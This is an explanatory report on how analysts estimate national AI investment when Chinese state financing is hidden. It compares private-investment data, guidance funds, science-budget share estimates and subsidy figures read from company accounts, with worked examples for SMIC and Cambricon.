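# Estimating national AI investment when state financing is hidden

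## What national AI investment means and why part of it is hidden

National AI investment is the money that a country's investors, companies and government put into developing artificial intelligence and into the chips and data centres that run it. Countries do not publish it as one figure, so people compare them using the parts that someone has counted. The most familiar comparison comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1.

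The same chapter notes that its figures, which come from the deal-tracking company Quid, leave out government-backed funding. In China, much of that funding passes through government guidance funds, which are state-sponsored funds that take stakes in companies in priority industries and also seek outside capital. Stanford HAI cites economists' estimate, based on records of the funds' investments, that guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

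The $184 billion covers 24 years and the $12.4 billion covers one, so adding them would wrongly shrink the American lead to about 1.5 to 1. Spread evenly, $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year, which would bring the 2025 ratio down to about 14 to 1. If the funds had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, the average would be $18.4 billion a year and the ratio about 9 to 1. Neither average is a measurement of 2025, because the estimate ends before that year.

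Comparing cumulative totals works a little better. Between 2013 and 2025, American AI companies attracted $757.3 billion of private investment and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Adding the guidance-fund estimate to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to roughly 2.4 to 1, though the two periods still do not match and some of the funds' capital is not the state's. The yearly ratio also varies widely. Based on Stanford HAI's growth rates, it was about 12 to 1 in 2024 and doubled in 2025, when OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times the Chinese total for that year.

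### Four quantities that people confuse

Private AI investment is money that private investors put into AI companies in recorded deals. Quid's measure covers financing such as venture capital and private equity for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes what companies spend from their own revenue. This matters a lot in China, where large internet companies pay for much of the work themselves. According to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025), researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected the technology giants and telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, more than five times the private investment figure.

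Stanford HAI also reports a broader total, "corporate investment", which was $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. It includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns existing companies without building anything.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. Research spending pays for developing new systems, including researchers' salaries and computing time. Servers that a laboratory buys for its research count as both, but rent for servers counts only as research spending because it is a running cost.

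The remaining quantity is the subsidy equivalent, the value of the advantage a recipient gets from the state. For a grant, this is the full amount. For a cheap loan, it is only the interest saved, since the borrower has to repay the loan. Economists call this saving below-market borrowing. Calculating it requires a benchmark rate, the interest rate that an estimator assumes a private lender would have charged the same borrower. One candidate in China is the Loan Prime Rate, a reference rate for bank lending based on quotes from commercial banks, but those banks include large state banks.

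Estimates also depend on how yuan are converted to dollars. At market exchange rates, a Chinese engineer's salary looks small beside an American one, although it may buy as much engineering. Purchasing power parity, a currency conversion that adjusts for price differences between countries, corrects for this but overstates how many imported chips the same yuan can buy. Some analysts therefore count chips instead of spending, converting different AI chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s (H100-equivalents).

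### Sources and uses

Anyone adding these quantities has to separate counts of sources, which record who provides the money, from counts of uses, which record what it buys. Suppose a Chinese AI company raises $100 million from a private venture fund and a guidance fund, borrows $50 million from a state bank, and spends it all within the year.

| Sources | $ million | Uses | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
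| Private venture fund | 60 | Chips and servers (capex) | 90 |
| Government guidance fund | 40 | Researchers' pay | 40 |
| State-bank loan | 50 | Electricity and rent | 20 |
| Total | 150 | Total | 150 |

Each side is a complete account of the same $150 million. An analyst who adds the funding round from a deals database, the loan from bank statistics and the servers from the company's accounts gets 100 + 50 + 90 = $240 million, which counts the servers twice. Double counting is just as easy across two companies. AI developers largely rent their computing from cloud providers, so an estimate that includes both the developer's rent and the provider's capex counts the same machines twice.

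The state supplied $90 million of the cash, which is the relevant figure for estimating how many chips the company could buy. Trade officials care about the advantage the company gained by getting better terms than private financiers would have offered, which is much smaller. If the bank charged 3% where a private lender would have charged 5%, the loan saved the company $1 million a year. If the private rate would have been 4%, the saving falls to $500,000. The guidance fund's stake is a subsidy only to the extent that the fund accepted worse terms than a private investor would have.

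Some deals also mix private and state money. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes state investors leading some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, studied cross-border AI deals in the Crunchbase database and could see the size of each round but not how much each investor contributed. If Quid's records have the same gap, the $12.4 billion already includes some state money, and adding the guidance funds would count it again.

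### How state money reaches Chinese AI companies

The Chinese state supports AI through at least six channels.

- Ministries and local governments pay grants out of their budgets. These can be small: CSET gives the case of iDeepWise, which won a 2018 industry competition and received 500,000 yuan ($75,400) in prize money and 20 million yuan ($3 million) in research subsidies over three years.
- Tax breaks reduce what a company owes, often in proportion to its research spending, so no payment ever appears in a budget.
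- State banks lend to technology companies, often cheaply. Loans outstanding to small and medium-sized technology firms stood at 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, by China Banking News' account of central-bank data.
- Guidance funds buy shares.
- Local governments supply land, power and computing below the market price. Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* describes local governments subsidising the electricity bills of AI data centres, and several cities hand out vouchers that pay part of a small company's computing bill.
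- State-owned enterprises, meaning companies that a central or local government controls, spend on AI themselves. The three big telecoms operators are the main example, and their outlays look like any other company's capex.

Fund announcements need care because a fund's size can be measured in four ways. Target capital is the amount sought, committed capital is what backers have promised, paid-in capital is what they have handed over, and invested capital is what has reached companies. By 2022, CSET reports, Chinese officials had set up 2,107 guidance funds with a combined target of 12.84 trillion yuan ($1.86 trillion), and these had raised about half of it. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists a $138 billion Chinese state venture fund for AI and other technologies. According to China Banking News, the fund's official purpose is to "drive nearly one trillion yuan in regional and private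 capital". One trillion yuan is about $138 billion, so the figure in the timeline is a hoped-for total that includes regional and private capital.

The mix of financing channels has been changing in a way that makes total investment harder to estimate. RAND, a US research organisation, found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement had levelled off or fallen since about 2022 as local budgets tightened, while the state relied more on guidance funds, targeted credit and mandates. An analyst who tracks only grants would see support weakening, whether or not total support had fallen.

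### Why the money is hard to see

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to notify one another of subsidies aimed at particular companies or industries. The OECD (2026) describes lack of transparency as a central obstacle to measuring industrial subsidies, and reports that the number of WTO members that notified no subsidies rose from 26 (23% of members) in 1995 to 117 (70%) in 2025. Some of the 117 may be late, since the count dates from October 2025 and many members miss the June deadline. Even the members that do file often leave out subsidies from local governments.

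China reports its subsidies to the World Trade Organization, but the United States complains that the reports are incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025), China filed nothing until 2006, five years after it joined, and its first three notifications listed no provincial or local subsidies. A 2019 filing covered about 500 programmes, but the July 2023 filing listed just over 150, mostly welfare schemes and others that China had no duty to report. The department enforces American anti-subsidy law, so it is a party to the dispute.

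Xiang, Yin and Zi (2025) give a more favourable assessment in *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies*. They digitised all of China's notifications from 2001 to 2022 and judge the coverage satisfactory. They found 12 new tax measures from 2021 that clearly required notification, and China had reported every one. The notifications also included about 80% of the subsidies that US investigators had named in cases against Chinese companies, with no sign that the missing ones clustered in sensitive industries.

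Both accounts can be largely right, because Xiang and colleagues tested whether China lists its explicit programmes, and such a list does not show how much the state spends in total. About 60% of the central government's entries are tax breaks, which are listed without a value. Local programmes appear only from 2015, and implicit support, such as a cheap loan from a state bank, is absent. The direct support with a stated value comes to about 0.8% of GDP. Agriculture receives nearly half of that support, and scientific research and technical services receive 1.6%. AI support can also go unreported because the WTO subsidy agreement formally covers only goods. China indicates that its notifications go further, but the agreement does not oblige it to report a grant to a company that makes software.

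Guidance funds are the hardest part of state financing to estimate. WTO staff tried to review them and could not determine their size, according to a July 2024 Reuters report (Farge, *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says*). The staff also said China had generally not notified the WTO of the incentives the funds provide. Beijing replied that it complied with WTO rules.

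When governments do not disclose subsidies, researchers can look for them in company accounts, since a firm that receives a subsidy normally has to record it. The OECD builds its subsidy database from such accounts. But Chinese companies are disclosing less. Many that once published itemised lists of their grants now give a single total under "other income", and several large state-owned aerospace and defence groups no longer put their financial statements online. As a result, the OECD could not produce a 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace firms. In the United States, by contrast, a 2021 accounting rule made companies report government assistance in the notes to their accounts.

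Some Chinese companies may have good reason to disclose little about their subsidies. Li, Tan and Zeng (2025) studied private firms in China and found that those with political connections disclosed less about where their subsidies came from and which policy justified them, mainly when the subsidies were hard to justify. Connected firms that disclosed more went on to receive fewer subsidies than other connected firms. This is a correlation, but it fits a system in which firms lose subsidies by being open about them. China's commerce ministry rejected the OECD's findings in June 2026, objecting to imprecise definitions and a biased sample of companies, according to MLex's *China rejects OECD findings on industrial subsidies* (2026).

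### Secret, scattered and unlabelled money

Investment can be hidden in several ways, which call for different estimation methods. Some of the money is secret. The Commerce Department describes Chinese agencies granting subsidies through "normative documents", administrative orders that they sometimes never publish. When they are unpublished, an estimator has to infer the support from indirect evidence, such as an interest rate that is too low for the borrower or an unannounced data centre.

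Much more of the state financing is public but scattered. City governments, for example, advertise computing vouchers so that companies will apply. Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* reports about 600 million yuan in vouchers in Shanghai, covering up to 80% of a small company's cost of renting computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists another 100 million yuan in Shanghai for training language models, 100 million in Chengdu and 30 million in Shandong. These four amounts total 830 million yuan, or about $115 million, which is under 1% of the private investment recorded in China in 2025. Finding all such subsidies takes patience and reading in Chinese, and can add little to the estimate.

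Other public money is disclosed but not labeled as AI. US estimates have this problem too, and private figures also leave out the $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants that Stanford HAI counts for the US government between 2013 and 2024. The sums are larger in China, where Beijing's 2025 budget report set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, a heading that covers every field of research. If 5% of it went to AI, the total would be 62 billion yuan, and if 10% did, it would be twice that. The difference is about $8.6 billion, more than two-thirds of the private AI investment that Quid recorded in China that year.

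## Government budgets and research grants

China's science budget has no heading for AI, so researchers estimate the AI part with a share method. They take an official spending total, choose a programme inside it that publishes its projects, estimate what fraction of that programme's money goes to AI, and multiply the total by that fraction. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the chosen programme resembles the rest of the budget and on how the researcher defines AI.

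### The estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold (2019) applied the method for CSET in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They started from the finance ministry's 2018 total for central and local science and technology, 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion). Just over half of it, 436.7 billion yuan, was under headings that were clearly for research and development. They treated basic research separately from applied research and experimental development because different programmes fund them.

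Acharya and Arnold sampled the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the grant money. The foundation's own statistics for its main grant programme gave 1.2% for AI and 3.2% for AI and automation together. Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share at 1–3%. As a check, they ran the same search on Chinese academic articles from 2018, and 3.2% matched.

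For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold sampled the National Key R&D Programs, a central government scheme that invites bids for sub-projects with set technical targets. They sorted 594 sub-projects from 40 funding calls by keyword under two standards. The loose standard counted a sub-project as AI if its description, or its parent programme's, mentioned AI, "smart" systems, autonomy or robotics, and 85 qualified. The strict standard required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, and 22 qualified. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among them. This gave AI a 3% share of the money under the strict standard and 13% under the loose one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because much of that money seemed to be for building robots and "smart" infrastructure.

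| 2018 spending | Official total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Civilian total | 436.7 | | 11.7–39 |

The civilian total is $1.7–5.7 billion. Nearly all of it comes from the second row, where the share is based on calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, about 1/27 of the budget. The calls ran from October 2018 to August 2019, so they reflect plans for the following years more than spending in 2018.

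### The unexplained 308.8 billion yuan

The ministry's itemised lines added up to 523.9 billion yuan, leaving 308.8 billion, or 37% of the science total, with no description. Sun and Cao, two scholars of Chinese science policy, had argued in 2014 that similar gaps in central government figures were defence spending. Acharya and Arnold used this argument to estimate the most China could have spent on defence research. If the whole gap was military, and if about 60% of it paid for research (the proportion Sun and Cao gave for 2011), the maximum was 185 billion yuan. Assuming that the armed forces spent 1–10% of their research money on AI, much as the civilian agencies did, they spent 1.8–19 billion yuan on it, or $0.3–2.7 billion.

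The low end of that range is not a lower bound, because it still treats the whole gap as military. The figures are also inconsistent, because a footnote splits the 308.8 billion into 88 billion of central spending and 300 billion of local spending, which total 388 billion. Whichever figure is wrong, most of the gap is local, and Sun and Cao's argument concerned central agencies. Counting only the 88 billion would lower the ceiling from $2.7 billion to about $0.8 billion. However, Acharya and Arnold included local spending because they doubted that defence research had shrunk, and 88 billion is less than the defence figure Sun and Cao calculated for 2011.

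Adding the civilian and military parts gives $2.0–8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold rated their certainty in this total as very low and advised readers to take only the order of magnitude from it, a few billion dollars. To estimate the military part more directly, CSET researchers later read more than 18,300 public contracts from the People's Liberation Army. According to the South China Morning Post, they concluded that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more. Public contracts leave out whatever the army buys in secret, but they record actual purchases, whereas the budget gap shows only that some spending is unlabeled.

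### How the definition of AI changes the answer

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) estimates the Chinese spending that is comparable to the US federal budget for non-defence AI research. It was written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. The researchers counted only central government money that was mainly for AI, funded research and was likely to be spent. For 2018 they found $138 million: $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the key programmes and $82 million from a new AI "megaproject", a central scheme for breakthroughs in chosen technologies. They call this a lower bound.

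They took their test for AI from the US government's accounts, which sort computing research into 11 categories. A project belongs under AI only if none of the other ten fits it better, so a robot with machine vision goes under robotics, and a network of sensors for a smart city goes under networked physical systems.

Colvin and colleagues' estimate of the AI share of the key programmes fell from 3.5% to 0.7% when they read the project descriptions instead of relying on keywords. They had award announcements for 1,216 projects worth 21.98 billion yuan, about 60% more money than Acharya and Arnold's sample covered. A keyword search picked out 61 projects, and the ones they could place in a category were worth about 776 million yuan, or 3.5% of the total. That is close to the 3% from Acharya and Arnold's strict standard, so the bigger sample made little difference. But many of the descriptions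 used the phrase "artificial intelligence" for work that had little or nothing to do with it, and only 11 projects, worth 162 million yuan, fitted the US definition.

The narrow definition works for comparing governments if both use it, but it understates the total. The US budget request for fiscal 2020 included $654.4 million in the AI category and another $319.1 million for AI in the other ten categories, so counting only the AI category misses about a third of the requested AI funding.

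Applying the institute's shares (1.0% for the foundation, 0.7% for the key programmes) to the 2018 budget totals gives about 3.3 billion yuan, or $0.5 billion, for civilian AI research. The top of Acharya and Arnold's civilian range is about twelve times that. Colvin and colleagues reject this kind of scaling. The two sampled programmes account for about 10% of the government's civilian research spending, nobody can inspect the other 90% as closely, and both teams chose programmes that they already knew to fund AI. These problems are a good reason to distrust any figure within the range, but less of a reason to ignore the range, which is wide enough to allow for a lot of error and still excludes some claims.

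### Where "tens of billions" came from

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, told an Air Force Association event that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Her method is not public, and she did not say that the money was the government's or that it was for research. Commentators added those claims. A year later Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman, writing in *The Hill*, compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020.

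Acharya and Arnold traced the claim and tested it against China's research budget. China reported about $63 billion of public research spending in 2018 across all fields, and even $20 billion for AI would have been about a third of that. For the claim to be true, China would have had to spend vastly more on AI than on its other strategic technologies, or leave huge sums out of its research statistics. They thought both unlikely. China funds many technologies heavily, and its officials are under pressure to raise research spending, which gives them more reason to overstate it than to hide it.

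That refutes the version of the claim about government research, but not Jamieson's figure, which may have covered everything Chinese companies and agencies would spend on AI.

Local announcements contributed to the same belief. In 2018, the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, which commentators compared with annual federal research spending in the United States. Colvin and colleagues point out that the Tianjin money did not appear to be an annual sum, to come from the central government, to be for research, or to have been paid out. The fund also planned to put 30% into smart manufacturing.

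### Budgets since 2018

China's budget heading for science and technology is now about 45% larger than in 2018. The journalist Liu, in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*, reported from finance ministry data that the government spent 1.206 trillion yuan (about $168 billion) in 2025, 4.8% more than the year before but less than the 1.24 trillion budgeted. Growth may have paused since. Liu (2026), in *前四个月我国科学技术支出2901亿元*, put spending for January to April 2026 at 290.1 billion yuan, down 1.8% from a year earlier.

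The central government's own spending is growing faster. Its 2026 science budget rises 10% to 426.4 billion yuan ($61.7 billion), according to *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (Chen, 2026). Basic research rises 16.3% to 116.9 billion yuan. Applied research falls 13.3% to 156.9 billion yuan, which the ministry attributes to the five-year planning cycle, since one plan ended in 2025 and officials are still settling some projects for the next. Grants from the science foundation, the sample used for the 2018 estimate of basic research, grow 6.1% to 41.86 billion yuan (CGTN, 2026).

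Nobody seems to have recalculated the unexplained part for a recent year. Chen accounts for basic and applied research, which leaves 152.6 billion yuan, or 36% of the central budget. This remainder is not comparable to the 37% gap of 2018, because it includes experimental development and administration, which the ministry itemised that year.

There seems to be no newer estimate of the AI share either, so any current figure has to rely on the old one. Acharya and Arnold's civilian range was 1.4–4.7% of the whole science heading, which would be 17–57 billion yuan, or $2.4–7.8 billion, in 2025. The true share has probably risen, since the foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, and by 2023 it was setting up projects on generative AI. If the share has doubled since 2018, the range becomes $4.7–15.7 billion. Reaching $20 billion would take about 12% of the entire heading,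 which is a lot but less far-fetched than the 17% it would have taken in 2018.

### Counting US awards one by one

The US government publishes individual awards, so researchers can add them up instead of extrapolating from a sample of a programme. Stanford HAI did this for 2013–2024 and got the $20.4 billion total mentioned earlier, of which $15.9 billion was grants and $3.9 billion was contracts. The rest was "other transaction agreements", which are more flexible. Spending in 2024 was about $5.9 billion. The researchers counted an award's money only from the point when AI work first appeared in it, to avoid inflating earlier years. The health department and the National Science Foundation each supplied around 40% of the 2024 grants, and the Department of Defense supplied 74% of the money in contracts and other agreements.

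Even detailed spending records depend on what is counted as AI. Stanford HAI counted about $1.2 billion in awards across all agencies in 2020. For fiscal 2020, officials announced nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research, and the Pentagon planned to spend another $4 billion. Some of this fourfold gap may come from comparing awards with plans and a calendar year with a fiscal year, but it probably also reflects defence programmes that budget documents count as AI but whose contract notices never use the term. The public database also omits classified contracts.

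Whether China or the United States appears to spend more depends on which estimates are compared. Acharya and Arnold compared their estimate of $2.0–8.4 billion for China in 2018 with US plans of roughly $5 billion for 2020, and concluded that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States. The same Chinese estimate is at least four times Stanford HAI's count of US spending in 2018, which was about $0.5 billion. Under the narrow US definition, the United States is ahead, with $654 million requested for 2020 against the $138 million that Colvin and colleagues could identify in China.

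### Spending that budgets miss

A complete count of grants would still miss much of what the Chinese state pays for. Grants from China's science foundation cannot pay a lead researcher's salary, while Colvin and colleagues note that its American counterpart covers up to two months of it. The general budget of a university or institute therefore covers part of the cost of a Chinese AI project, without labeling it as AI. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, puts the Chinese Academy of Sciences' budget for basic research in 2023 at 170 billion yuan. That figure must include other activities or money from outside the state budget, since the central government's entire allocation for basic research in 2026 is only 116.9 billion yuan.

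Local governments account for roughly two-thirds of spending under the science heading, and they publish less uniform records than the ministries in Beijing. The heading excludes tax breaks and cheap loans, and Acharya and Arnold expected it also to exclude money that goes through guidance funds, which are a separate channel.

Company spending is the largest omission from government budgets. China's research spending from all sources passed 3.92 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). The government's science budget heading would cover less than a third of that even if all of it went to research. The imbalance is probably greater for AI. The 2018 shares imply government AI spending of 17–57 billion yuan in 2025, at most about an eighth of the 490 billion that Renmin University researchers forecast for the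 technology giants and telecoms operators.

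## Subsidies and tax breaks in company accounts

Company accounts can show subsidies that governments leave out of their own reports. They also combine money from every level of government, which helps in China because local offices pay most of the grants. *Far From Normal*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Boullenois, Kratz and Rosen, 2025), gives the example of the train maker CRRC. The central government paid 3% of the grants that CRRC disclosed for 2022, provincial governments paid another 3%, and lower levels of government paid the remaining 94%.

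Company accounts also exclude money that a government announced but never paid, so using them avoids the mistake commentators made when they counted Tianjin's announced $15 billion AI fund as money spent.

### Reading a subsidy from the accounts

A Chinese company usually records a cash grant as "other income" on its income statement, and researchers add up that line across companies. But the company has some choice about how to record the grant. Suppose a chipmaker receives 100 million yuan towards a 500 million yuan machine that will last five years. It can report 20 million yuan of the grant as income each year. Or it can subtract the grant from the price, book the machine at 400 million yuan, and report 20 million yuan less depreciation each year. Profit is the same either way, but under the second treatment the income statement has no subsidy line. The OECD warns that even when there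 is one, the recorded grant may differ from the cash paid that year.

Company accounts do not list tax breaks separately, so researchers have to compute them. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), subtracts a company's effective tax rate (the tax it owes divided by its profit) from the statutory rate (the rate the law sets for ordinary companies).

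For example, suppose a company earns 2 billion yuan before tax, after spending 1 billion on research. At China's standard rate of 25%, it would owe 500 million yuan. But most companies in China can deduct their research spending twice, which cuts the taxable profit to 1 billion yuan and the tax to 250 million, an effective rate of 12.5%. Multiplying the difference between the two rates by the 2 billion yuan of profit gives a tax benefit of 250 million yuan.

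If the same company had lost 2 billion yuan, it would have owed no tax with or without the break, and the method would record no benefit. The extra deduction could still lower the company's tax in later years if it sets the loss against future profits, but the accounts for the loss-making year would not show this.

*Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), measures tax support using the tax and fee refunds that listed companies report. Refunds are easy to find, but some may only return overpaid tax, and a company that pays a lower rate gets no refund for it. The OECD instead estimates what each company saved through particular tax provisions, which takes judgement, for instance when only some subsidiaries of a group qualify for a lower rate.

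### From listed companies to the whole economy

Garcia-Macia and colleagues used the accounts of more than 5,000 listed Chinese firms for 2010–2023 to estimate that total support for favoured industries was 4.4% of GDP in 2023, or roughly $800 billion. Cash subsidies were 2.0% of GDP, tax benefits 1.5%, and cheap credit and land the other 0.9%.

Most Chinese companies are not listed, and their accounts are not in the data. Garcia-Macia and colleagues reach 4.4% of GDP by assuming that these companies received support at a similar rate to the listed ones, an extrapolation they call "heroic". If unlisted firms received nothing, the total would fall by more than three-quarters, to about 1%. If they received half as much as listed firms, relative to their size, it would be about 2.7%.

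The cash component depends even more on the extrapolation. Zhu and Guo (2026), in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, added up the subsidies in the annual reports of more than 5,300 non-financial companies listed in mainland China. They work at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank whose members include government officials, and wrote the paper to rebut the OECD. Their total peaked at 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 and then fell every year, so it was less than 0.2% of GDP in 2023. The IMF paper's cash figure for 2023 is more than ten times as large.

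Zhu and Guo's count looks sound, at least for 2022. A study by Germany's Kiel Institute, cited by the American technology think tank ITIF (2025), found €35.3 billion (about 250 billion yuan) of subsidies at 5,260 listed Chinese firms that year, which is within roughly 10% of Zhu and Guo's figure. The estimates for 2019 differ more, with 281 billion yuan in DiPippo and colleagues' CSIS report and about 176 billion in Zhu and Guo's count. One reason may be that the CSIS report included companies listed outside mainland China.

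It is hard to say whether unlisted firms receive as much support as listed ones, but two facts suggest that most do not. Many subsidy schemes favour large companies, even relative to their revenue, according to Boullenois and colleagues. Regulators also give priority to listing applications from companies in strategic industries, so firms that the state wants to help are overrepresented on the stock market. However, some large unlisted state-owned enterprises, such as the aircraft maker COMAC, receive much larger subsidies than most listed companies in their industries. The true total is probably well below 4.4%, but above the 1% estimate that excludes unlisted firms.

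DiPippo and colleagues handled the same gap differently. They multiplied the sales of all state-owned enterprises by the ratio of subsidies to sales at listed ones, which gave 304 billion yuan for 2019. They then added about 133 billion yuan for listed private firms. Because the government publishes no total for private firms' revenue, they made no estimate for unlisted private firms, in effect setting their cash subsidies to zero. They say the real figure could be much higher.

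Their full estimate covers nine forms of support, including cheap credit, land and state investment funds. To avoid counting research support twice, they subtracted large firms' share of research tax breaks from the refunds. The total was at least 1.73% of GDP in 2019, or $248 billion at market exchange rates and $407 billion at purchasing power parity. They describe this estimate as conservative. The US State Department funded the work.

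A few months later, Scott Kennedy, one of the three, revised the estimate to about 4.9% of GDP, or $700 billion a year. Chen (2022) reports in *Big Spender* that most of the increase came from higher estimates for financial tools, such as guidance funds and cheap loans. Kennedy also added government procurement, which the original report had left out for lack of a reasonable way to value it. Procurement was a large form of support for electric vehicles, since government departments bought more than 40% of those sold in China between 2009 and 2017.

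The revision also widened the gap with the United States, though by less than the published ratios suggest. The original report found that China spent more than twice as much as the United States in dollars, while Kennedy's later ratio of about 12 to 1 appears to compare spending as a share of GDP.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Central government programmes that state a value | 0.8% a year since 2008 |
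| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, without the extrapolation | Cash, tax, credit and land, with nothing for unlisted firms | About 1% in 2023 |
| DiPippo and colleagues | Nine forms of support, with no grants or tax refunds for unlisted private firms | 1.73% in 2019 |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, with the extrapolation | Cash, tax, credit and land, with unlisted firms treated like listed ones | 4.4% in 2023 |
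| Kennedy's revision | Procurement added, and higher values for financial tools | 4.9% a year |

The estimates near 1% and those above 4% conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. The year makes little difference, since DiPippo and colleagues found that the Chinese total fell only from 1.89% of GDP in 2017 to 1.73% in 2019.

### The largest manufacturers

The OECD avoids the extrapolation by making no claim about the whole economy. Its Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations (MAGIC) database covers 525 of the world's largest manufacturers in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Its staff collect the figures by hand from annual reports, bond prospectuses and similar documents, which lets them include some unlisted companies. They take grant figures mainly from company reports, work out tax savings partly from their own reading of the accounts, and estimate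 the value of cheap loans.

In 2024 these companies received $108 billion in subsidies, or 1.3% of their revenue. The ratio was higher only in 2009, when the financial crisis had cut sales by 15%. Between 2005 and 2024, Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support relative to their revenue as companies based in OECD countries, depending on the region.

The comparison groups companies by where they are based, regardless of which government subsidized them. Tesla, for example, has received substantial grants in China, according to a European Commission investigation, and such grants would raise the American average. The gap between what the Chinese state and other states pay is therefore probably a little wider than the gap between what Chinese and other companies receive.

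Much of the gap comes from loans. By Zhu and Guo's reading of the OECD data, subsidies averaged 2.4% of revenue at the Chinese companies, and cheap loans made up 1.6 percentage points of that. They argue that without the loans Chinese companies would have received no more than manufacturers elsewhere, and they dispute the benchmark interest rate the OECD used to value the loans. Older OECD figures cited by Boullenois and colleagues suggest that grants and tax breaks were less equal. Tax concessions alone were worth 0.75% of revenue at Chinese companies and 0.32% at companies based in OECD countries. Excluding loans, subsidies as a share of revenue were probably between one and about two times as high at Chinese companies as elsewhere.

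Zhu and Guo also object that the OECD's 147 Chinese companies are too few to support conclusions about China's new industries. In their larger sample, subsidies were only 0.3% of revenue in 2025. But this figure covers only cash subsidies, and about two-thirds of the money went to older industries. Both studies can be right about their own companies, because the OECD chose the largest manufacturers in industries that governments tend to support.

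Chipmaking is the industry in the database closest to AI. Subsidies to chipmakers averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide between 2005 and 2024, but reached nearly 10% at Chinese chipmakers in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 subsidies to chipmakers worldwide grew, but the ratio fell slightly because sales rose by 30%. The OECD publishes only regional totals from the database, not figures for individual companies.

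### Support that never reaches the income statement

Boullenois and colleagues sort Chinese state support into two groups. Conventional support includes grants, tax breaks, and cheap loans, equity, land, energy and materials. Unconventional support includes implicit state guarantees that steer credit to favoured companies, rules that keep foreign competitors out, industrial parks that local governments build for chosen industries, and political pressure on private firms to coordinate. They sensibly do not calculate a total, since nobody has a good way to put a price on many of the unconventional forms.

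Only grants and some tax refunds appear as separate lines in a company's accounts. VoxChina's *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* describes a study that used a language model to sort Chinese policies by the tools they use. Fiscal subsidies were the most common tool but appeared in only 41% of the policies.

The grants that companies do report are also a poor guide to the state's priorities. More than 99% of the listed companies in the Kiel study received some subsidy in 2022. Rhodium's analysis of company accounts found that firms in the industries covered by Made in China 2025, the government's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, have recently received about as much in grants as other listed firms. Local governments also use grants to protect jobs and growth, so an analyst cannot assume that a grant to an AI company was meant to promote AI.

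### AI and chip companies

The method works best on a company like SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which is listed and profitable. Zhu and Guo count 1.1 billion yuan in subsidies to SMIC in 2018, nearly 5% of its revenue and more than three times its net profit of 0.4 billion yuan. By 2025 subsidies had fallen to 2.3% of revenue and 22% of net profit. These figures cover only cash, not the tax breaks and cheap loans that the OECD includes in its figures for Chinese chipmakers.

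Cambricon, which designs AI chips, is harder to assess. Zheng (2026), in *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit Since Listing*, reports a net profit of 2.1 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 6.5 billion, after losses in every year since the company listed in 2020. A comparison of tax rates would have shown no tax support before 2025. For 2025, the result would depend on how much of its past losses Cambricon could deduct from its profit. If the deductions reduced its tax bill to zero, the method would count 25% of the profit, or about 515 million yuan, as state support. That would equal 8% of revenue, even though most countries normally allow companies to deduct past losses.

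Cambricon's cash grants are harder to see in its accounts. Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports a net profit of 2.06 billion yuan, or 1.77 billion without one-off items. Chinese companies usually count government grants unrelated to their normal business as one-off items, along with things like investment gains. The difference of 290 million yuan, or 4.5% of revenue, is therefore a rough upper limit on grants of that kind. The grants could be higher if one-off losses offset part of them.

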